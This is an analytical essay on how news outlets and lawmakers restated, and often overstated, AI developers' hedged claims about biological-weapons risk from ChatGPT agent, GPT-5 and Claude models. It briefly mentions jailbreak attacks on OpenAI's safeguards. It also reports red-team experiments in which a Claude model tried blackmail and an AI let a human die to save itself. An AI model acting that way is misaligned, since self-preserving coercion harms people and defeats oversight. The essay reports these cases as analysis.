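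The agent was only a minor improvement on earlier models. On the virology questions that OpenAI had used in February, a version of the agent without safeguards scored no higher than earlier models. On the questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it beat every earlier model but scored below the median scientist's 42%. On questions about unwritten know-how, every model scored above 63%, the score that put a scientist with a doctorate in the top fifth, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%.

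OpenAI also corrected its April report that o3 scored 43% on the procedure questions, just above the median scientist. After OpenAI did more to exclude answers that the model could have looked up, o3 scored lower, and no model matched the median scientist. Part of the evidence behind the April warning therefore no longer held by the time OpenAI acted on that warning.

SecureBio found a clearer gain. Eight of its staff used the agent without safeguards and judged it better than o3 at tasks that required finding and combining many sources, and about as capable on the rest. They thought the ways it had improved would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

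The agent's score of four out of ten on the hard literature questions, against o3's 1.5, overstates its advantage because SecureBio picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which came out three weeks later, reports that o3 scored 44% on the whole benchmark. The sample is also small. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would still have got four or more right about one time in 20. SecureBio also gave the agent 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, and the agent failed them too.

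Seven outside experts in biosafety and biosecurity then spent three to five hours each with the unmitigated agent. They saw "substantial potential" for it to help users, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, because it could compress days of research into minutes. They also found wrong details that could set a partly experienced person back months and thousands of dollars. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill, and that the real danger was a resourceful, persistent novice. As with o1, the experts gave opinions and did not measure how much the agent improved anyone's work.

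### A quiz for novices

OpenAI measured people's performance in a separate trial. It hired contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not in biology, which is close to OpenAI's definition of a novice, and gave them two one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons. Each person took one quiz with a search engine and other ordinary resources but no AI model, and the other with ChatGPT agent. Graders scored the long written answers on how specific and complete they were.

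| Subject of the quiz | No AI model | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| A bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI stated that its ± meant a 95% confidence interval, whereas Anthropic had not said in May what its ± meant. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 14 points on the toxin quiz and 16 on the other. It tested whether the agent's effect exceeded that benchmark, got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, and concluded that the agent did not have a large effect.

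The conclusion holds up fairly well here because p-values so close to 1 are evidence against a large effect. Merely failing to show a large effect doesn't ordinarily mean the effect is small, since a trial with five people would fail too. If the true effect had been 0.6, results this weak would have occurred about 5% of the time for the toxin and 1% for the bacterium. The published intervals put the true difference between −3 and +15 points on the toxin quiz and between −13 and +11 on the bacterium quiz. The agent may have given moderate help, but a gain like the 38 points in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 is very unlikely.

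The two trials measured different things, though. Anthropic had removed the safeguards from its model. OpenAI's contractors used a pre-release version of the product, which OpenAI said elsewhere in the card included safety training and early versions of its blocking systems. OpenAI reported the trial as a test of those safeguards, and it offers some reassurance about the product. But it can't show whether the model without them could help a novice, which is what the High threshold is about.

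It was also the only direct measurement of how much ChatGPT agent, roughly as sold, helped novices. None of the July news articles discussed below reported it.

### "This means the model can provide meaningful assistance"

The morning after the launch, Fortune published *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025), by the reporter who had covered the June forecast. The headline presents the ability as established, although OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of it, and the word "warns" attributes the claim to OpenAI.

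The summary under the headline makes a less certain claim, that safety researchers "found the model could also potentially help novices create biological threats". The article's first sentence is less certain still, listing spreadsheets, travel bookings and, "just maybe", a biological weapon among the things the tool makes easier.

Nolan wrote in the second paragraph that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices and enable them to create known biological or chemical threats. This is nearly the wording of the definition in OpenAI's framework, but Nolan presented it as a finding about the model. Nolan could have written that OpenAI was treating the model as if it could provide meaningful assistance.

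Nolan then added the framework's warning of more frequent attacks by non-state groups. That warning applies to a model released without safeguards. ChatGPT agent had safeguards, but Nolan did not mention them until the fourth paragraph.

The word "precautionary" appears in the fifth paragraph. In the sixth, Nolan cited Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully guide a novice. This contradicts the second paragraph, because if the classification meant that the model can help novices, OpenAI would have had the evidence that Gu said it lacked. Nolan included everything a careful reader needs to correct the headline, but anyone who stopped after two paragraphs would have been misinformed.

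*OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Agent*, published the same day by the laptop and gadget site Notebookcheck, made the same error. Its writer reported that the agent now ranks high for biological and chemical risk, "which means" what the framework's definition says, copied word for word. The article kept the word "counterfactual", which Nolan had dropped, but included no caveat. Since the writer quoted the framework directly, the error was probably independent of Fortune's.

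OpenAI's staff did not make the label easier to explain. Gu wrote in her own post that the company classifies a model as High if, before safeguards, it could significantly lower the barriers to misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". Her definition makes the level itself precautionary, whereas the framework requires the model to provide the help. Under her definition, Nolan's sentence would have been accurate if it had said "could" instead of "can".

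### Boaz Barak's post

Nolan's strongest quotation came from a social media post by Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Barak wrote that some people think models only provide what a search would find, which may have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today". He said "the risk is very real", based on OpenAI's evaluations and its experts. He added that "we can't say for sure" that the model can enable a novice to create severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

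The two halves are compatible, since a risk can be serious before anyone has confirmed it. Barak also explained why the precaution mattered more openly than the system card did.

His "definitely" refers to a different claim, that models now offer more than a search does, and the card's evidence for it is mixed. The models had beaten most scientists on unpublished questions about know-how, and the seven experts thought the agent's answers approached those of a specialist. But the agent's clearest gain over o3 came on questions whose answers were in the scientific literature, where a patient searcher could have found them. OpenAI did not report a trial comparing novices using the unmitigated model with novices using a search engine, which would be needed to support the claim.

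Like Jared Kaplan in his interview with TIME, Barak made a strong claim and a weaker one close together. Nolan quoted both, but other writers could quote only one.

### Semafor, IBTimes UK and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), a short newsletter item, appeared five days after the launch. The headline states the increased risk as fact, but the first sentence says that the model "might raise the risk". Semafor did keep the most important verb, reporting that OpenAI was "treating" the model as High.

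Semafor gave as the reason that the model could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quoted words come from the end of a sentence in which OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this, and Semafor left out that beginning. Readers could tell from "could potentially" that the help was only a possibility, but not that testers had looked for it and were still unsure.

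Semafor also gave "designing a virus" as an example of the harm, which suggests a new threat. OpenAI had asked specialists from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences, to test the unmitigated model on novel threats. The specialists found that it could summarise published work but did not significantly help them design anything new and dangerous.

Part of Semafor's item probably came from the Transformer newsletter *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, which Semafor quoted and which also used the example of planning a holiday. Transformer opened with the same clause, but put "might" before it and printed OpenAI's full caveat a few paragraphs later. Transformer wrote that "we appear to be reaching the point" where AI systems may present a serious biorisk without safeguards. Semafor's quotation started at "may", which left out the hedge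 "appear". Transformer was a little selective too, since it reported that the agent could turn days of research into minutes but not that its errors could set someone back by months.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025) changed the meaning of OpenAI's caveat. OpenAI had said that it lacked definitive evidence of what the model *could* do. The article reported that there was no direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe biological harm, but that testing "revealed it could assist non-experts in carrying out harmful actions". Almost no product has caused harm by its launch day, so the reworded caveat no longer limits the claim about what the model could do.

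The article later states that internal testing and external audits "confirmed" the model's ability to give step-by-step help that could simplify the creation of biological threats. OpenAI had reported worrying results from outside testers, but it had explicitly not confirmed that novices could use such help. IBTimes UK credited Fortune for Barak's remarks but quoted only the stronger half, leaving out "we can't say for sure". Barak had also told readers that an *unmitigated* agent "could narrow" the gap in knowledge, while IBTimes UK wrote that such models "are now capable of bridging" it. The article does describe the safeguards at length, but it gives less attention to the uncertainty.

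Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, handled the label better. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she followed the classification with "This means", as Nolan had, but went on to say that OpenAI "believes there is a risk that Agent could" meaningfully help novices and that it was taking a precautionary approach. She also praised the company for acting "even without definitive evidence of risk". This was a small slip, because OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that Agent could help novices in this way, and would presumably say that it had plenty of evidence of risk.

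Teran was also the only one of these writers to report that OpenAI had prepared for experts as well as novices. Her account was too reassuring in one place, where she wrote that OpenAI "discovered" that making a weapon would take weeks or months of interaction with an AI system. OpenAI had inferred this from a model of how an attack might unfold, and had warned that the analysis was sensitive to its assumptions. She was writing a commentary on safeguards for readers who follow biosecurity, so she had less reason than a news editor to lead with the danger.

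### What OpenAI did not explain

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, raised a problem with the card that the news stories had missed. He wrote in AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* that it was "very unclear" how OpenAI thinks its test results translate into risk, or which results would worry it. He agreed that the agent might be able to help novices. But o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful help.

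If he is right, the headlines got the date wrong. They described a danger that had arrived with ChatGPT agent, but the tests gave nearly as much reason for concern about a model that OpenAI had released in April without High safeguards. OpenAI could fairly reply that virology questions are a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory, but that would apply to the agent's results too.

Stein-Perlman also pointed out that OpenAI's argument for safety now relied on safeguards rather than on its models lacking dangerous abilities. He thought the weakest part of the new argument was the assumption that users could not keep bypassing those safeguards. OpenAI reported that safety training alone produced safe answers to 88% of one set of difficult prompts and 97% of another, and that a separate monitor caught 84% of dangerous content in a third. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven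 universal attacks on early versions, all of which OpenAI then patched. Stein-Perlman considered this moderately strong evidence, but expected sophisticated users to bypass the safeguards more effectively than the test prompts did.

He was less satisfied with security against theft. The framework also requires High safeguards for security, and OpenAI did not say whether it had met that standard. Even so, he ranked OpenAI's work equal to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's and above every other company's.

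### GPT-5 and the repeated sentence

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. The company treated gpt-5-thinking, the slower and more capable part of the system, as High capability. OpenAI reused the sentence about definitive evidence and a precautionary approach almost word for word in the introduction to the system card, adding "Similarly to ChatGPT agent".

In the biology chapter, OpenAI wrote in August that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" of High capability and that it was applying the level "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". In July, it had suggested that small gains might already have brought ChatGPT agent to that level.

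The results fit that milder wording. SecureBio compared GPT-5 with o3 on its own benchmarks and gave human experts questions suited to their specialties.

| SecureBio benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

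On a new OpenAI test of mistakes in unpublished procedures, GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point. With its safeguards on, it refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer and more hazardous tasks. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in April, but in August it treated GPT-5 as High with about the same scores. That supports Stein-Perlman's complaint, and outsiders could learn little from the label alone about how GPT-5 differed from o3.

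The repeated sentence attracted much less attention. Fortune's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025) and Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025) covered the launch without mentioning the biology classification. Transformer had put biological risk at the top of its issue on the agent, but its *GPT-5 is no slowdown* opened with the underwhelmed reception of the new model.

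Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025) covered the classification in one sentence near the end, reporting that OpenAI, as with the agent, was "proceeding as if" GPT-5 ranked high for biological threat capability, and had added safeguards. That sentence is shorter than any of the July versions and closer to the card than most of them.

Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's much anticipated GPT-5 has finally arrived* made the opposite mistake to Fortune's. It reported that OpenAI had "no evidence" that GPT-5 could help a non-expert cause harm. Leaving out OpenAI's word "definitive" made an unresolved question sound almost like a finding of no risk, although SecureBio's figures had just shown the model well ahead of human experts on questions about pathogens.

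In the table, each row covers only the passage it names.

| Version | How sure? | Who is helped? | With what? | Known or new? | Safeguards? | Now or later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent card | No "definitive evidence" | Novices | Creating severe harm | Omitted | Added as a precaution | Now |
| Barak, stronger half | "Very real" | Omitted | More than a search provides | Omitted | Omitted | Now |
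| Barak, weaker half | "Can't say for sure" | Novices | Creating severe harm | Omitted | Releasing without them would be irresponsible | Now |
| Nolan, headline | "Has the ability" | Omitted | Developing weapons | Omitted | Omitted | Now |
| Nolan, second paragraph | Stated as fact | Novices | Creating threats | Known | Omitted | Now |
| Notebookcheck | Stated as fact | Novices | Creating threats, compared with other tools | Known | Omitted | Now |
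| Semafor | "Raises" in the headline, "might raise" below | Novices | Designing a virus or other weapons | Suggests new | "Taking precautions" | Now |
| IBTimes UK | Testing "revealed" it | Non-experts | "Harmful actions" | Omitted | Described at length | Now |
| Teran | "A risk that Agent could" | Novices; experts in a later passage | Creating biological agents | Omitted for novices; known for experts | Described at length | Now |
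| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology chapter | No "definitive evidence"; "on the cusp" | Novices | Creating severe harm | Omitted | Added mainly for readiness | Now, with later updates in mind |
| Axios on GPT-5 | "As if" | Omitted | "Biological threat capability" | Omitted | Added | Now |
| Data Phoenix on GPT-5 | "No evidence" | Non-experts | Creating harm | Omitted | Added | Now |

### Why August was quieter

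Novelty probably accounts for much of the difference. Fortune and IBTimes UK both told readers near the top of their July articles that OpenAI had never applied this classification before, which was no longer true in August. A second use of the label is less newsworthy, even though the order in which OpenAI applied it doesn't indicate how dangerous each product is.

OpenAI offered the agent to paying subscribers but made GPT-5 free to everyone on ChatGPT, which Goldman put at about 700 million people a week. If editors had weighed the risk by how many people could use the model, they would have given the August classification at least as much space as the July one.

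Other explanations are possible. The industry had awaited GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship, for two years, so coverage of its prices, benchmarks and rivals left less room for biological risk. Different reporters wrote the Fortune stories, and OpenAI's biology chapter was calmer this time. There are too few articles to separate these causes from novelty.

Axios may have been accurate partly because it mentioned the classification only in passing and needed only to report what OpenAI had done. Writers who led with the label in July had to explain what High meant, and two of them presented the definition as a finding. But someone who read both of Fortune's launch stories would have read in July that an OpenAI product could help make bioweapons, and would not have learned in August that the company had applied the same classification to GPT-5, which it was now giving to everyone.

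## How lawmakers, witnesses and campaigners used the statements, 2025 and 2026

Some members of Congress had heard about AI and biological weapons long before OpenAI called a model High or Anthropic first used ASL-3. On July 25, 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Anthropic published its first safety framework two months later, and OpenAI published its o1 system card more than a year after the hearing.

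### Dario Amodei before the Senate, July 2023

According to *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, Amodei based his warning on six months of work by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in producing a biological weapon involve knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks", and that Anthropic had found that the AI tools of the day could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". From a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two or three years later, he forecast "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces.

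Amodei separated the finding from the forecast and, unlike OpenAI in 2025, gave the forecast a date. His argument is weaker where he went straight from AI filling gaps in knowledge to many more people carrying out attacks. He called the need for expertise "one of the things that currently keeps us safe", which implies there are others, such as laboratory skill and access to materials.

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, had read the witnesses' written statements and restated the forecast before Amodei spoke. He said a number of them had "put the timeline at 2 years" before the most severe biological dangers appeared, and that it might be shorter. The original forecast described a substantial risk in two to three years, but Blumenthal left out the third year and spoke of the dangers as something that would appear, rather than as a risk. He cited the witnesses but no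 published test, so he was relying partly on a company executive's account of that company's research.

The Reuters report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (Bartz, 2023), made one of Amodei's claims stronger than it was in his testimony. It quoted him as saying "We found that today's AI tools can fill in some of these steps" but left out the words that followed, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". The next paragraph was as careful as the testimony and made up for most of the omission, reporting that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon and that Amodei saw a "medium-term" risk.

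She also printed a sentence that differs from the transcript. In the transcript, Amodei's sentence about what AI might do in two to three years ends with the words about "enabling many more actors" to carry out attacks. In the Reuters quotation, those words begin a new sentence about a grave threat to national security, which has no date and omits the words "substantial risk". Her quotations differ slightly in other places too, so she may have worked from a text that Amodei's staff had handed out.

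### Jack Clark before the House, June 2025

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, appeared before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on June 25, 2025, when Amodei's two-year timeframe was nearly over. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. Clark did not mention that decision, though the hearing was an obvious place to explain it.

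Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, discussed biological weapons in a few sentences. He wrote that as Anthropic's systems get better at science, they also get better at its dangerous parts, since "a good biologist can also make biological weapons", and that careful testing and controls could mitigate these risks. The spoken version, in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), had "talented biologists" instead of "a good biologist" but was otherwise almost the same.

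Clark was speaking as a company executive and did not cite the system card. William Saunders had paraphrased the o1 card for senators almost phrase by phrase in 2024, but Clark offered a comparison with a human scientist. The comparison left out all the qualifications in Anthropic's card, so listeners could not tell who would get help, with which part of the work, or how sure Anthropic was. It also implied more than Anthropic had claimed, because a good biologist can do laboratory work and Anthropic had mostly tested what people could write down with the model's help.

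Clark told the committee that "we can mitigate these risks", which was more reassuring than Anthropic had been in May, when it expected flaws in its first attempt at the new safeguards. The statement is true if "mitigate" means reduce, but a member could easily have heard that the company had dealt with the problem.

He testified that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, "exhibit the same risks" without the protections that Anthropic and others add. In an addendum, he reported results from Anthropic's own tests, including a combined score out of 100 on evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens.

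| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | About 17 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | About 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | About 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Over 80 |

On these figures, the Chinese models carried the same kind of risk but had much less of the relevant ability. Clark reported an exception. On the hardest questions from one weaponization evaluation, R1 did better than the newest Claude models, and all of them did better than human experts.

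The numbers support Clark's claim about protections much better. Anthropic asked the models 24 expert-level questions about weaponization. The updated R1 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic expected a model to refuse at least half, and the second Claude model just met that minimum. Clark did not say whether the separate classifiers Anthropic had added to Opus 4 were running during the test.

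A committee member who read the addendum would still have had trouble interpreting it. Clark gave no human score for the pathogen tests and no level at which Anthropic would worry. Anthropic had concluded in May that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards, even though its score of over 80 looks alarming. The system card could have cleared this up, because it includes the thresholds and the reasons for treating the two new models differently.

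Three months earlier, Anthropic's submission to the White House had described its own model's biological abilities as "concerning" and asked the government to build up its testing. Clark also asked for federal testing, but only after asking for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and he described American models as the ones whose risks a company could manage. The change of emphasis suits a company that competes with DeepSeek. It also suits the subject of the hearing, where Clark had only a few minutes to speak.

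The blogger thezvi argued in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark kept declining chances to tell members important things, and that Anthropic "shouldn't be 'attempting to reassure' anyone" on the basis of testing. His main concern was AI that surpasses human abilities, but the criticism also applies to the biology passage, because Anthropic had already published the ASL-3 decision and Clark could have mentioned it in one sentence.

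Clark was more careful about another result. He told members that Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional executive, but that Anthropic had produced this behaviour "in an extreme experimental situation" and had not seen it in the real world. The ranking Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then asked about a similar experiment, in which an AI called Alex had let a human die to save itself. Clark answered that Anthropic put its models into edge cases, where they sometimes did things that the company had to study. When Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes," Clark replied, "Correct."

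Qualifications are easily lost in that format. Krishnamoorthi had limited time and wanted a plain answer, and Clark could not honestly have said no. The conditions appear in the transcript a few lines above the word "Correct", but a short clip of the exchange would probably omit them.

Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, gave the strongest warning about biology that morning, saying that AI systems "in the wrong hands and without guardrails" could develop "incurable super viruses". He was discussing artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, and did not attribute the claim to any company. The first four members to question the witnesses asked about chips, privacy, immigration, propaganda and state laws, and none followed up on biological weapons.

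### The House biosecurity hearing, December 2025

On December 17, 2025, the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and biology. One witness was Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025) wrote that some of the information in large language models "could potentially enable a bad actor", such as a terrorist group, to design and conduct a bioweapons attack. She wrote that AI agents "may" add to this risk "in the absence of safeguards", a condition that most news articles about OpenAI's forecasts had dropped.

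Pannu referred to the companies' safety evaluations in general terms and took her evidence about the models' abilities mainly from public tests. She reported that some models outperformed expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge, but that models did not yet beat human experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 subjects. Citing a test of biological data analysis, she wrote that current systems needed "significant development" before they could work as an independent colleague.

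Pannu's definition of uplift is less careful. She wrote that "AI uplift increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack", and that companies run evaluations to determine "how much uplift their models provide". Measured uplift can be zero, but someone who read only these two sentences would conclude that the models already enable more people to carry out attacks and that companies are only measuring how many. An attentive reader would understand her meaning from the "could potentially" immediately before them, but a staff member who copied only the definition into a briefing would leave that qualifier out.

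Pannu also made one reassuring statement without a hedge, writing that the latest models answer many biology questions but "refuse queries related to biological weapons". But in Clark's test, two Claude models had refused about half of the questions. Pannu probably meant that developers train the models to refuse.

Pannu's testimony described two sources of risk, chatbots and what she called biological AI models, which learn from genetic sequences and other laboratory data rather than from text and mostly serve expert scientists. Some biological models can design new biological material, and she cited researchers who had built complete AI-designed genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The distinction bears on several mistakes in earlier news coverage. When a journalist wrote in 2024 or 2025 that a chatbot could make "novel" threats, the word was wrong for the chatbot but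 would have had some basis as a worry about biological models. Even for biological models, Pannu placed the design of new pandemic pathogens in the future and noted that present models have "significant performance limitations".

Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, used the idea without any of these limits. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Clarke (2025) accused the Trump administration of leaving the country less prepared for a pandemic, whether caused by a natural virus or "a virus created by Artificial Intelligence". She cited no developer or test. Taken literally, her phrase fits the bacteriophages, but nobody had shown that AI could create a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Her argument did not depend on that, because the cuts she objected to would weaken the response to any outbreak. Elsewhere in the statement, she called such dangers the "AI threats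 of tomorrow". Frank Pallone, the full committee's senior Democrat, attacked Republican health insurance policy in his opening statement.

Republican members also assumed the threat was real. In the exchanges published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, Dan Crenshaw said the hearing had covered "all sorts of scary things" and asked about the good uses. Russ Fulcher asked which parts of a May executive order would "stop these threats". Pannu answered that the order called on Congress to mandate gene synthesis screening, under which companies that make DNA to order would have to check what they were making and for whom. The chairman, John Joyce, a physician, asked whether existing safeguards and reporting systems were adequate.

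No one in these exchanges quoted a system card, a company executive or a news story, so no one misquoted one, but a sceptical member also had no source to check. Saunders's listeners in 2024 could have compared his sentence with OpenAI's. A phrase like "these threats" can't be compared with an original, so how serious it sounds depends on what each listener already believes.

### The June 2026 letter and Fortune's headline

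The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* backed the screening measure that Pannu recommended. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed it, along with DNA manufacturers, biologists and former national security officials. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, posted it on June 4, 2026.

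The signatories stated as fact that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about technical laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but called the evidence of what this means for present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They wrote that there was "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". They also wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", since scientists and governments had argued for it for decades.

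These hedges probably helped to hold the group together. The signatories included Boaz Barak, who had called the risk "very real" when ChatGPT agent came out, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. The two could hardly have agreed on how dangerous current models are, but both could accept that the evidence was mixed and that checking DNA orders was sensible anyway.

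Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the letter for Fortune on June 5 under a headline that begins *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* and continues that they did so to warn Congress that "AI is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". The letter was about something that might happen, but the headline presents it as happening now. The headline also replaces the letter's concern with knowledge with designing and creating weapons. "Design" suggests new weapons, while the letter's only example of the underlying danger is the reconstruction of viruses from DNA, which scientists first described more than 20 years ago.

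The article quotes the sentence about "a real possibility" in full, so a reader who reached the fourth paragraph could see that the headline had overstated it. Quiroz-Gutierrez left out "genuinely mixed" and the statement that the case for screening does not depend on AI. He also cited a New York Times report that experts had found publicly available models could provide information on making and spreading biological weapons. That claim is about the present and may have influenced the headline, but it came from the newspaper, not the chief executives.

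Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". The article carried this description under a headline that presented the measure as an emergency. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a screening bill in February, and Wentzel hoped the letter would help it pass.

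Some of the other versions also changed the letter's claim. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* accurately reports the letter's request and its comparison with virologists, but the letter does not mention amateurs. The headline may rest on other research, since good answers to experts' questions don't establish whether a model can coach a beginner, as Luca Righetti had found with o1.

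Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed the letter and went further than its text when she published her reasons the next day. She wrote that AI and DNA synthesis together "can meaningfully lower the barrier to misuse", in the present tense, while the letter said that barriers may erode "meaningfully" in the future. She was more careful than the letter on a smaller point, writing that AI outperforms "many" PhD-level virologists.

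A month later, Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) mentioned the chief executives' letter and attributed to "some experts" a warning that AI tools have the "theoretical capacity" to develop new deadly pathogens. The word "theoretical" keeps the uncertainty, but the warning describes the tools, rather than people using them, as developing the pathogens, and the threat as new.

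| Version | How sure? | Who is helped? | With what? | Known or new? | Safeguards? | Now or later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | "Real possibility"; present evidence "genuinely mixed" | "Bad actors" | Knowledge needed to obtain weapons | Omitted | Omitted for AI; asks for checks on DNA orders | Later |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, headline | Stated as fact | Omitted | Designing and creating weapons | Suggests new | Omitted | Now |
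| The Decoder, headline | Stated as fact | Amateur virologists | Coaching | Omitted | Omitted for AI | Now |
| Wormuth | "Can" | "A wider pool of users" | "Misuse" of AI and DNA synthesis together | Omitted | Omitted for AI; supports checks on DNA orders | Now |
| Nextgov | "Theoretical capacity", according to some experts | Nobody; the tools act | Developing pathogens | New | Omitted | No date |

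### Greg Casar and the blocked accounts

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five cases of biological research. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the company had banned several accounts over eight months for research into highly contagious diseases. Anthropic suspected that the researchers were affiliated with a government or military in a country where it does not allow its products, were deliberately hiding their identity and location, or both. In one case, researchers had tried to use Claude for a grant application about mutating a mosquito-borne virus. In a case involving bird flu, the researcher got only clerical help from Anthropic's weakest class of models.

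Anthropic also wrote that it had found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use its technology for nefarious purposes. The work might have been legitimate, such as vaccine research, and the company had closed the accounts as a precaution. The decision resembles a precautionary classification, applied to users instead of a model, because Anthropic banned them without showing that they meant harm.

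Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded on social media the same day. "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," he wrote, and he called on Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI "like creating biological or nuclear weapons". Common Dreams presented his post as a reaction to Anthropic's report. Casar named no source in the passages it quoted, so he may have read the report or only the news coverage.

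Anthropic had blocked research that could have contributed to a weapon, by scientists whose purpose it did not know. Casar described this as "weapons of mass destruction". Someone who saw only his post would assume that the company had caught people building them.

Casar's point about "voluntarily" is much stronger. Pannu had told the House in December that companies may report the results of their safety evaluations to the government but that no federal law requires them to. His argument would be the same if Anthropic had left the five accounts open, and whether or not the scientists were making vaccines, because a company was still deciding alone, with limited information, who might be dangerous.

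His proposed ban on using AI to create biological weapons fits that problem less well. Quiroz-Gutierrez had noted in June that a 1989 law already makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop or possess biological agents for use as a weapon. The ban would therefore mostly repeat existing law unless it also required developers to prevent that use. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had also just proposed broader measures, including a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI and a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator was in place.

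Congress's own researchers were more careful when they briefed lawmakers on the same kind of evidence. In one sentence that appears to describe Anthropic's report, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* says that the people concerned were "working scientists" and that the report did not "assert that they intended harm".

### Must a lawmaker wait for proof?

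Lawmakers who state a hedged claim more strongly than its source have a serious defence, because legislation is slow and the harm may be irreversible. Blumenthal argued at the 2023 hearing that Congress must not repeat its mistake with social media, which he described as the decision "to delay and disregard the dangers". At the same hearing, Amodei recommended a testing regime for new models. Nearly two and a half years later, Pannu described federal testing that still depended on companies volunteering. If Congress waits for a developer to write "we have definitive evidence", it will start drafting a law when that law should already be in force.

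Beall gave a different reason when asked about state regulation. He argued that a hands-off approach to nuclear energy may have led to an accident, that the accident led to a "massive regulatory overcorrection", and that the country lost much of its nuclear energy as a result. On this view, modest early rules could prevent an overreaction later, so people who want AI to succeed should want Congress to act before anyone has proved the danger.

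Both are arguments for acting under uncertainty, so a lawmaker can make them without presenting the danger as proven. Hiding the uncertainty weakens them, because an opponent who finds the original wording can then dismiss the whole case. Beall's example is also a reason not to overstate the danger, because if fear after an accident can produce rules that are too strict, fear after a headline can too.

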